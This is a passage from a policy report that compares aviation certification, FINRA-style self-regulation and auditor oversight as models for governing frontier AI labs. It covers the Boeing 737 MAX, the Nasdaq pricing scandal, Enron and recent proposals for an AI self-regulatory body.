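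In effect, the FAA waives some small penalties to learn about hazards it would otherwise miss. The reports are a biased sample because people have most reason to report mistakes that they think the FAA may have noticed anyway, so the number of reports doesn't measure how common a hazard is. California's AI law instead requires companies to report serious incidents.

Accident investigation is also separate from enforcement. Under ICAO's standards, its purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, which the FAA must answer but can reject. Because the board doesn't write the rules, it can criticise them without criticising its own work. Many countries have nothing comparable, and accident investigation is the weakest area in ICAO's audits, with an average score of 56%.

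The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) tries to act on hazards before they cause a crash. After two airliner disasters in 1996, a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed CAST to work towards that goal. Its members identify what caused past accidents and choose the remedies that should remove the most risk. Airlines and manufacturers adopt these remedies voluntarily. Since 2007 the non-profit MITRE has run a companion programme that pools airlines' flight data and safety reports, with protections against using them for punishment.

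CAST reported that the fatality risk on US commercial flights had fallen by 83% by 2007, slightly better than its target. It then aimed to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) treats aviation's voluntary schemes as a model that AI industry groups can learn from.

Other changes could explain much of the fall. The mid-1990s were unusually bad years, so some improvement was likely anyway. During the same period, airlines replaced older jets, improved simulator training and installed devices that warn pilots of mountains and other aircraft. CAST promoted some of these changes, but the FAA also made some of them compulsory, so it is hard to separate their effects. Chance also matters when crashes are this rare. A country that averages one fatal crash every two years has about an 8% chance of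 going five years without one.

Good data are also useful only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The safety board then found earlier records of 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years.

### How Boeing's employees came to act for the FAA

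A national regulator must approve the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can fly it. For Boeing, that regulator is the FAA, which has delegated part of the work to outside specialists for more than 50 years. The most detailed account of how this delegation went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation.

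In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which lets a manufacturer set up a unit of its own employees to decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether a design meets the rules. Boeing pays its authorised representatives, but they should act for the FAA while they do this work. The programme also gave the FAA less say in who was chosen.

The FAA was supposed to delegate routine, low-risk items and keep novel or safety-critical ones. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the new Boeing 737 MAX, about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, for some 1,500 Boeing representatives, or more than 60 representatives per engineer.

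Boeing knew from its 2016 survey that these employees were under strain. Of the representatives who replied, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions whose members included FAA staff warned the agency about its plans. They argued that a company with a lot of money at stake would not always judge its own compliance correctly, and that later spot checks would rarely catch an unsafe design.

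Penalties were also small. Under a 2015 settlement over earlier failings, Boeing faced up to $24 million in additional penalties if it broke its promises. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had broken some of those promises and that the FAA had not imposed the additional penalties. A 2011 order from the Indonesian airline Lion Air, mostly for the MAX, was worth $22 billion, about 900 times the maximum additional penalty.

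### What Boeing did not disclose

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS used readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

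Boeing told the FAA about MCAS, but in a way that made it look unimportant. At a technical meeting in May 2012, Boeing gave it two lines in 482 slides, according to the inspector general's timeline described by Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing presented it as a minor change to an existing system and said it would work only at high speeds. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to keep describing it as an addition to that system. According to the minutes, calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the representatives working for the FAA agreed with the plan.

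Boeing also had evidence of danger. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the authorised representatives knew about the test. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA, and the rules did not require them to. In 2015 and 2016, representatives also raised concerns within Boeing about a faulty sensor and about repeated activation, but Boeing did not properly address either.

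In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could work at low speeds and move the horizontal stabiliser, the control surface on the tail, more than four times as far. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but the official responsible did not know about the redesign, though some FAA flight-test staff did. The FAA had originally kept MCAS for its own review, but late in the process it delegated final approval to Boeing.

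Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA also relied on Boeing to identify which changes were significant, and that Boeing did not list MCAS.

### Two crashes and a late grounding

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to switch off the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention that the crew had switched off the power. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

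The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, an FAA risk analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In February 2019, a draft review by the FAA office that supervised Boeing found that MCAS complied with the regulations. Boeing still maintained that pilots needed only written material about MCAS.

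On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

By 12 March regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said that the agency's review gave no basis for grounding the aircraft and that no foreign regulator had supplied data to justify doing so. The next morning Boeing showed FAA officials how closely the two flights matched, along with physical evidence from the crash site. The FAA grounded the aircraft at 3 p.m. that day.

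The FAA and the foreign regulators had much the same information, but the FAA wanted evidence that the aircraft was dangerous before grounding it. The foreign regulators grounded the aircraft, a new model that had crashed twice in five months, until someone could show that it was safe.

The FAA's good record may have made it overconfident. Two months before the first crash, it announced that US airline deaths per passenger had fallen 95% over 20 years. But that record came from older aircraft and could not show whether the FAA had understood a new one.

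### What the FAA took back and what it returned

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened its terms. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and the FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf. The law also restricts the delegation of novel safety-critical features and allows fines for supervisors who pressure these employees.

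According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), an expert panel required by law made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted them all. A separate 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations, two of which were still open in 2026. One of the two is for the FAA to update its rule on assessing new technology added to an existing aircraft model, as MCAS was to the 737.

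The FAA also took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to fly. It did this for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022, after production problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, and the FAA limited Boeing's production. In May 2025 it still renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years.

Under an arrangement announced in FAA (2025), Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks from 29 September 2025. Over eight months, the FAA found similar production quality whoever issued them. It returned the job to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026, according to FAA (2026).

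Alternating weeks let the FAA make a direct comparison before it decided, which regulators can rarely do. But Boeing knew about the comparison and had every reason to be careful. The trial also tested how well Boeing builds aircraft, while the MCAS failure came from how Boeing and the FAA approved a design.

### Is delegation unavoidable?

Regulators around the world delegate certification work because manufacturers know their own products best. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. A regulatory office of 45 people could not have repeated the work of 1,500 people, and a regulator that tried to repeat it would have to hire many of the same engineers.

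A gap in expertise does not explain why the FAA missed the danger of MCAS. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's certification engineers examined the system in detail, and some understood for the first time how all of it worked. They could have done so in 2016 if Boeing had told them about the redesign and the FAA had kept the final decision. The delegated share of tasks also rose from a third to 87% in about three years, and the gap in expertise probably did not grow that fast.

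Some delegation is probably unavoidable, but a regulator does not have to let the company decide which features deserve attention. It can ask the company to run thousands of tests and still choose which results to examine. To do that, the regulator needs enough engineers to recognise a risky feature, and the company must have a legal duty to disclose changes.

Those measures would not have fixed everything, because the FAA sometimes had the expertise and information it needed but its managers did not act on them. They overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. The committee's staff described the FAA's failures as regulatory capture, and the record partly supports that description. The problem may have continued after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator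 tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

### Why the wider system survived

Each state controls its own airspace, so other regulators could ground the MAX without permission from the FAA or a vote at ICAO. They could also reject one model without rejecting every American certificate. A more rigid arrangement might have forced them to either accept the FAA's judgement or leave.

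Other regulators did not automatically trust the FAA again when it cleared the MAX in November 2020. The European regulator ran its own tests and approved the plane two months later, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. No state left ICAO over the affair. Leaving would have made little sense, because a country that abandons the common standards loses its claim to have others recognise its certificates.

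Independent regulators limited the damage but did not prevent it. They had accepted the FAA's original approval in 2017, and most let the MAX keep flying after the first crash. Like INPO and the NRC at Davis-Besse, they relied on information from the company. The system's other defences were no better suited to catching the fault. The EU's list of banned airlines, which included Lion Air from 2007 to 2016, targets weak airlines and weak governments, but this fault came through the regulator that others trusted most. The Air Current reported that ICAO's 2024 audit of the United States found no significant safety concerns. Such an audit checks whether a regulator has the laws and staff to do its job, and the FAA had both when it approved the MAX.

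## Securities brokers: self-regulation under a government supervisor

The FAA lets individual manufacturers check their own aircraft on its behalf. American securities law goes further and leaves much of the regulation of stockbrokers to one private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them and punishes those who break the rules, while a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. This makes FINRA a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). In 2026 several technology executives backed the idea of an SRO for frontier AI, and the Trump administration began considering one.

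### How FINRA works

A firm that trades securities for customers must join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels has to leave the business. Nuclear utilities had a similar reason to stay in INPO, although no law required them to join, because a utility that left could have lost its insurance. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms (Thomas 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). Their fees fund a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA (2026) says it accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts how it spends them, which reduces the temptation to fine members to pay staff.

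FINRA drafts its own rules, but the SEC has final authority over them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major rewrite needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them.

FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. A firm can appeal a decision to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. According to the Federal Register, the council's ruling usually becomes final unless FINRA's board chooses to review it. The firm can then appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal court.

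The board has 22 to 25 members, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). One is the chief executive, ten come from the industry and the rest represent the public. This public majority dates from a scandal in the 1990s.

### From the Maloney Act to Nasdaq

In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with the new SEC ready to step in. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this arrangement to the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade directly with each other instead of on an exchange. Dealers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, in 1939. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the industry would take the lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun behind the door and hoped never to use it, according to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

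In 1975 Congress gave the SEC a more active role by making more of the SROs' rules and disciplinary decisions subject to the agency's approval or review. By then the NASD had a commercial interest of its own. In 1971 it had launched Nasdaq, an electronic stock market that became the second largest in the United States, and it owned this market while also policing the dealers who traded on it.

### The pricing convention

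Dealers called market makers stood ready to buy and sell each Nasdaq stock. They bought at one price, the bid, and sold at a higher one, the ask. If the best bid was $20.50 and the best ask was $20.75, a customer who bought a share and immediately sold it lost 25 cents. Small investors usually had to accept these prices.

Prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. For many stocks, however, dealers used only even eighths, or quarters, so the gap between the best bid and the best ask could not be narrower than 25 cents. A customer who bought and later sold 1,000 shares therefore lost at least $250 to the gap, compared with $125 if the gap had been an eighth. The appendix to the SEC's report on the affair describes a rule of thumb that a dealer whose own bid and ask were 75 cents or more apart should quote in even eighths. Several traders testified that senior colleagues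 had trained them to do so.

The convention survived even though the average Nasdaq stock had eleven competing market makers and some had more than fifty. One reason was that narrowing the gap won a dealer little business. According to the main report, SEC (1996), dealers generally filled their own customers' orders at the best displayed price, even when a rival had posted it. Everyone could also see a narrower quote on the screen immediately. Dealers who broke the convention received complaining phone calls, and some rivals refused to trade with them. Quick detection and retaliation, which help competitors keep a safety agreement in the repeated games described earlier, helped Nasdaq dealers overcharge investors.

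The Justice Department found no evidence that all the dealers had expressly agreed on the convention, and the SEC's findings were consistent with that.

### What the brokers' association knew

The NASD's Trading Committee discussed the convention on 27 June 1990. One member called it an "ethic" of the market, and two others said anyone who broke it would get phone calls asking why. The committee decided this was an internal matter for a traders' trade association, and the NASD did not investigate.

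In a June 1992 memo to the NASD's top management, a senior NASD executive described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure on dealers who narrowed their prices, and recommended protecting those dealers from harassment. The NASD again did not investigate. When *Forbes* reported on the phone calls in August 1993, the same executive told colleagues, "I believe this to be true."

In May 1994, a study by the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz made the pattern widely known and suggested that dealers were tacitly colluding. The NASD publicly denied it and commissioned research to discredit it. The SEC also found that the NASD had once paid $1,000 for the right to stop an outside economist from publishing research, in case the results were embarrassing.

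Supporters of self-regulation say that insiders know their industry better than any government official. The NASD did have this knowledge four years before the public, but it also had strong reasons not to act on it. Its member firms held a majority on the board, and market makers dominated the committees that ran Nasdaq. Local committees elected by members had to approve a disciplinary case before the staff could bring it, and then judged the case themselves. The NASD's managers also saw the wide gaps as a commercial problem in competing with the New York Stock Exchange.

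Dealers broke other rules too. They had to report each trade within 90 seconds, but between February and December 1994 they reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late, forty times the rate on the New York exchange.

The SEC began a formal inquiry only in the autumn of 1994, after the study, a series of lawsuits and critical newspaper articles. A 1963 study of the securities markets had already described dealers who shared customers' information, ignored their own quotes and set wide gaps between buying and selling prices by committee. In 1996 the SEC accepted that it shared responsibility for preventing such conduct. Its legal powers made a difference once it used them, because its staff could demand thousands of hours of recordings of traders' phone calls.

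### The repair and FINRA's request to change it

The SEC published its findings in August 1996. The settlement order, SEC (1996), censured the NASD but imposed no fine, because the NASD had committed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. At least half the seats on its board and main committees had to go to public and non-industry members, and an independent consultant would check the NASD's progress for three years. The NASD had already begun to reorganise on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman, giving its board a non-industry majority and putting regulation and Nasdaq into separate subsidiaries.

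The order also gave the NASD's staff sole discretion over whom to investigate and prosecute. The local committees lost their veto over disciplinary cases and their say over new members, and the Federal Register (2011) describes their role as "significantly narrowed". Ending the veto may have mattered more than changing the board seats. Under the old system, the board heard disciplinary cases on appeal, so even a board made up entirely of public members could not have ruled on a case that a local committee had blocked.

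The NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, which removed the conflict between owning a market and regulating it. On 30 July 2007 it merged its regulatory work with the New York Stock Exchange's to form FINRA, according to the Federal Register.

The new body, FINRA, and its supervisor, the SEC, soon missed a much larger fraud, Bernard Madoff's scheme, which collapsed in December 2008. FINRA had regulated Madoff's brokerage firm, and the SEC had looked into the business several times after warnings from outsiders. As at Davis-Besse, a second overseer did not make up for the failure of the first. FINRA later created an office for whistleblowers.

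FINRA now wants to reverse part of the 1996 reforms. On 2 November 2026 it asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public members on its board by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The smallest board allowed under the proposal would have seven industry members, five public members and the chief executive. FINRA argues that it no longer owns a market, that professional staff control enforcement, and that the SEC would still supervise it. The audit committee would keep its public majority.

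The sale of Nasdaq is a good argument for ending the safeguard that the SEC imposed after a scandal, since ownership of Nasdaq caused much of the trouble. But dealers also protected the convention because it made them money, and brokers still profit from lenient rules. If the SEC agrees to end the safeguard, it will have lasted about thirty years.

### How the idea reached AI

Thomas, a legal researcher, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026 to end the race between labs described earlier. If every lab had to belong to one body and follow its rules, careful labs would no longer lose customers to hastier rivals. The law would also have to exempt the body from antitrust rules, which can prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down. Thomas suggested building it from the Frontier Model Forum, an association that most leading American labs had already joined.

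In June Google published a framework that used the FINRA structure under the name "FARO". On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a standards body that the labs would fund and the federal government would supervise. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Labs would submit models voluntarily at first, and once the tests had proved useful, testing could become a condition of release in the United States. Accounts differ on how long before release labs would submit their models. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) gives up to 30 days, while *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least 30.

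Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan would give both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards, according to the report, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. Banks worried about AI-assisted hacking, and labs were tired of improvised government restrictions on their newest models.

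Hassabis's proposal appealed to people who rarely agree. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objected to the voluntary start and asked for independent audits and a precise timetable for making the system compulsory. FINRA's history supports Bengio's case for a compulsory system, because its authority over brokers depends on the fact that they cannot legally trade without it. A voluntary body would be more like Responsible Care in its early years.

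### Thomas's design

The most detailed plan comes from Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, published on 30 July. It covers any organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). Thomas accepts that this threshold measures the scale of training, not what a model can do, and wants a capability test to replace it eventually. The supervising agency would control the threshold, because members would be tempted to set it to suit themselves. The agency could also add individual companies that had structured themselves to avoid the rules. That power would not obviously cover a developer that found a way to build a dangerous model with less computation but was not trying to avoid the rules.

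Thomas doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor. The SEC has decades of experience with self-regulatory organizations (SROs), but it cannot test whether a model would help someone develop biological weapons. Thomas would build the supervisor around the testing staff of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three seats. The member companies would elect the industry governors, whereas the April version gave every company a seat. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independents. Thomas wants governors whom both sides respect, but the rule also gives the industry a veto. On a board with ten industry governors, as FINRA's has now, five of them could keep out a strong critic of the labs.

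The supervisor could ask the SRO to propose a rule on a given subject by a fixed deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas's proposal combines two existing models. The federal energy regulator can order the electricity industry's SRO to propose a standard but cannot penalise a poor response, while the SEC can rewrite its SROs' rules. Thomas argues that without the threat of the supervisor writing its own rules, an SRO would do best to write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop.

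The SRO's staff would audit each model from the choice of training data through monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety tests even if a company used them only internally. The SRO would handle minor breaches with measures such as extra testing. The supervisor could suspend a model or impose a large fine, and could act against a lab directly if the SRO failed to.

Companies that sell computing power would pay for all this through a levy and pass the cost on to their customers. Customers running foreign or open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on American computers would therefore contribute too. Thomas also expects the levy to reduce any single lab's leverage over the budget. That effect would be limited because some of the largest sellers of computing power, including Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models. The body would need a lot of money because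 a good AI engineer is paid about $1 million a year, by Thomas's estimate.

Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no votes. American cloud companies could offer only those versions of foreign models that the SRO had certified. The supervisor would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those it had cleared. Companies could deploy only those on the register, and would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still get hold of a foreign model. In the longer term, Google proposes that each country test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals, much as aviation regulators do with aircraft.

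Thomas concedes that Congress could give a government agency the same advantages, but argues that it never has. The body that inspects company auditors comes close, since it has its own levy and pays salaries well above the civil service's.

### A handful of labs instead of thousands of brokers

Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, and only six companies signed the White House accord. Thomas sees advantages in a small membership, because a supervisor can watch a dozen labs closely, whereas Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. The example of INPO supports the idea that small groups are easier to watch, because the chief executives of its 26 utilities could all sit in one room and hear each other's grades.

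A small membership also makes it easier for members to protect each other. Thomas replies that labs will want the SRO to scrutinise their rivals, since each rule burdens some labs more than others. That may work for a rule that burdens one lab in particular, but it would work less well for a rule that delays every lab's releases by a month, which they might all prefer to see loosely enforced. The average Nasdaq stock had about as many market makers as the AI body would have members, and those market makers punished competitors who offered customers a better price.

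Expulsion would also be a weaker threat against AI labs. If FINRA expels one small broker, its customers can move to another. Barring one of six leading labs would disrupt the many businesses that rely on its models, and the government might step in to prevent it. Suspending a single model is a more credible threat, provided the lab can offer an older version in its place.

Critics say that FINRA is already too soft on large firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply, which is the calculation Becker described. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but Kahn reports that it labeled none in the first year, although a consulting firm identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

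Thomas argues that every form of regulation risks capture, and that an SRO at least brings lobbying into a formal, public process. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, allows SROs a narrow role but insists that they cannot replace public oversight. Nguyen and colleagues compare labs that pay for their own evaluation to the companies that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that money from outside the industry pay for defining what "safe" means, that labs fund shared testing tools, and that independent institutions carry out the tests. This would address the NASD's main weakness more directly than adding a few public seats, because no committee of members could decide what to overlook.

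### The constitutional objection

American courts let private bodies help with regulation only if public officials keep ultimate authority over them. This rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, has already limited FINRA. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, FINRA had tried to expel a brokerage through a fast-track procedure. A federal appeals court concluded, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case.

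An AI body that could block a model's release would face the same challenge. Thomas tries to meet it by having the supervisor approve every rule, hear appeals and share the power to enforce. The Cato Institute's essay points out that each added approval or appeal makes the private body slower and more like a government agency, when speed was a main reason for having it. The essay instead proposes several specialised bodies, such as one for cybersecurity and another for biology, and would leave fines and bans to federal agencies. Because labs might then look for the most lenient body, it also proposes a common minimum standard.

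In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, makes the more radical claim that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Morgan argues that FINRA enforces federal law, but its leaders are not appointed in the way the Constitution requires for federal officers. The foundation has made the same argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

Morgan considers a private board illegitimate because the president cannot dismiss it, so closer supervision would not answer the objection. Thomas values that independence most. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas relies on a private board to protect AI oversight from political swings. The courts may be cautious about agreeing with Morgan, because they would then have to strike down FINRA as well.

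Government's lack of expertise remains a problem either way. In a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), law scholar Kevin Frazier takes the constitutional limits seriously but judges existing government systems unsuited to detecting the risks of advanced models.

### Rules without settled tests

The SEC could count late trade reports on Nasdaq because the rule required them within 90 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues argue that frontier AI has no comparable measures. Models quickly reach the top scores on existing tests, results come without a stated margin of error, and a certificate may be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. Evaluators also see only what each lab chooses to show them, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time.

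Thomas replies that an SRO can revise its tests faster than Congress can amend a law. Under the April plan, a new benchmark would take effect at once, and the supervisor could suspend it later. Faster revision helps when good tests go out of date, but not when nobody knows how to test for the danger. In that case, a lab could reasonably dispute a failing result.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a lab's procedures and its continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on one day. They also recommend openly describing early results as provisional. Procedures are easier to check, but Responsible Care relied on them too, with little effect on pollution. An AI body would therefore have to keep comparing the procedures it approved with how models behaved after release.

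Some findings would be too dangerous to publish, such as a working method for attacking power grids. Nguyen and colleagues propose public ratings, confidential reports for the lab and classified details for the government. Researchers could compare the public ratings with later accidents, which they can't do with INPO's secret grades.

### Where the plan stands

Hassabis told Axios that the new body should be running before the end of 2026. In July Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan linked to Bessent, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan left open who would pay for the regulator and which tests it would run.

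By early December Congress had not created an SRO for AI. The White House accord of September is voluntary, and the main bills in Congress would put a regulator in the Commerce Department. Thomas had also suggested a way to start without Congress. The president could use the Defense Production Act to shield a voluntary agreement among labs from antitrust law, and federal agencies could then buy only from labs that followed the agreement's standards. A lab that didn't need government contracts could still stay out.

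## Company audits: inspectors paid by the inspected

Any American company that sells shares to the public must have an outside accounting firm check its accounts every year. Unlike a stockbroker, who cannot pick a regulator other than FINRA, the company chooses its auditor, and it also pays the auditor's fees. Investors rely on the auditor's opinion but did not hire the auditor. An auditor that refuses to approve doubtful accounts may lose the client to a competitor. AI labs that hire their own evaluators create the same conflict of interest.

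### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, used partnerships run by its own executives to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop such a risky client. They kept it, and a partner wrote in a summary of the meeting that fees could reach $100 million a year. Soon afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist who had objected to its accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

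In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million since 1997. It filed for bankruptcy the following month. Staff at Enron's auditor, Andersen, had shredded documents about the audit, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had given up auditing and lost nearly all its staff.

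All of Andersen's partners shared the firm's reputation, but Enron's fees mattered most to the few in Houston who served the company. This weakens the argument, made by defenders of client-paid audits, that no single client is worth an audit firm's reputation. Enron brought in well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by that argument Andersen should have been strict.

### The repairs of 2002

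Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must now hand it to a colleague after five years. A committee of independent directors, not the company's executives, hires the audit firm.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body under the SEC that inspects auditors. It writes auditing standards and can fine or bar firms that break them. Public companies and brokers pay most of its budget through a yearly fee, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*, so an audit firm cannot punish it by taking business elsewhere.

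The PCAOB annually inspects audit firms with at least 100 public clients and inspects smaller ones at least every three years. By law it must publish a report on each inspection. No other American regulator with inspection powers has that duty, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

Inspectors select some of a firm's audits, mostly risky ones, and count an audit as deficient if the firm lacked enough evidence for the opinion it signed. The audited accounts may still be correct, as the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, points out. The four largest firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. Their combined deficiency rate was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021, and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025).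 It fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for each firm.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Firms care about these figures, and KPMG once cheated to improve them. It hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, so its staff could revise the files before the inspections. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this scheme and cheating on internal training exams. An AI lab that learned an evaluator's test questions in advance could similarly improve its results.

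### A weaker inspector and better results

The PCAOB, which produced the 2025 results, was under political attack that year. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

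In December 2025 the PCAOB cut its 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and planned to reduce its staff from 864 to 817. It then approved a further cut, to $350 million for 2027, which needs the SEC's approval and would leave the budget about 12% below its 2025 level (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It also decided to close its office for investors' concerns (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*) and has proposed no longer requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

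An essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog questions whether the four largest firms improved as much as the reports suggest. At their earlier pace of improvement, their rate would have been 14 to 17% in 2025, and the essay puts the odds of a drop from 20% to 8% by chance at about 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB had published a staff study to explain a smaller improvement the year before, but it published none this time. The reports also came out more than four months later in the year than the previous set, and the board completed them on three different dates over nine weeks. Firms can privately challenge findings in a draft report, and the essay suggests that the board removed some findings after such challenges, though it acknowledges that this is speculation.

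The improvement may also be real. EY attributes it to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The 8% rate is not far below the 12% of 2020, when Deloitte's rate was 4%. Inspectors still found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). That would fit either better work by the largest firms or special leniency towards them. The draft reports would help show which, but they are confidential by law.

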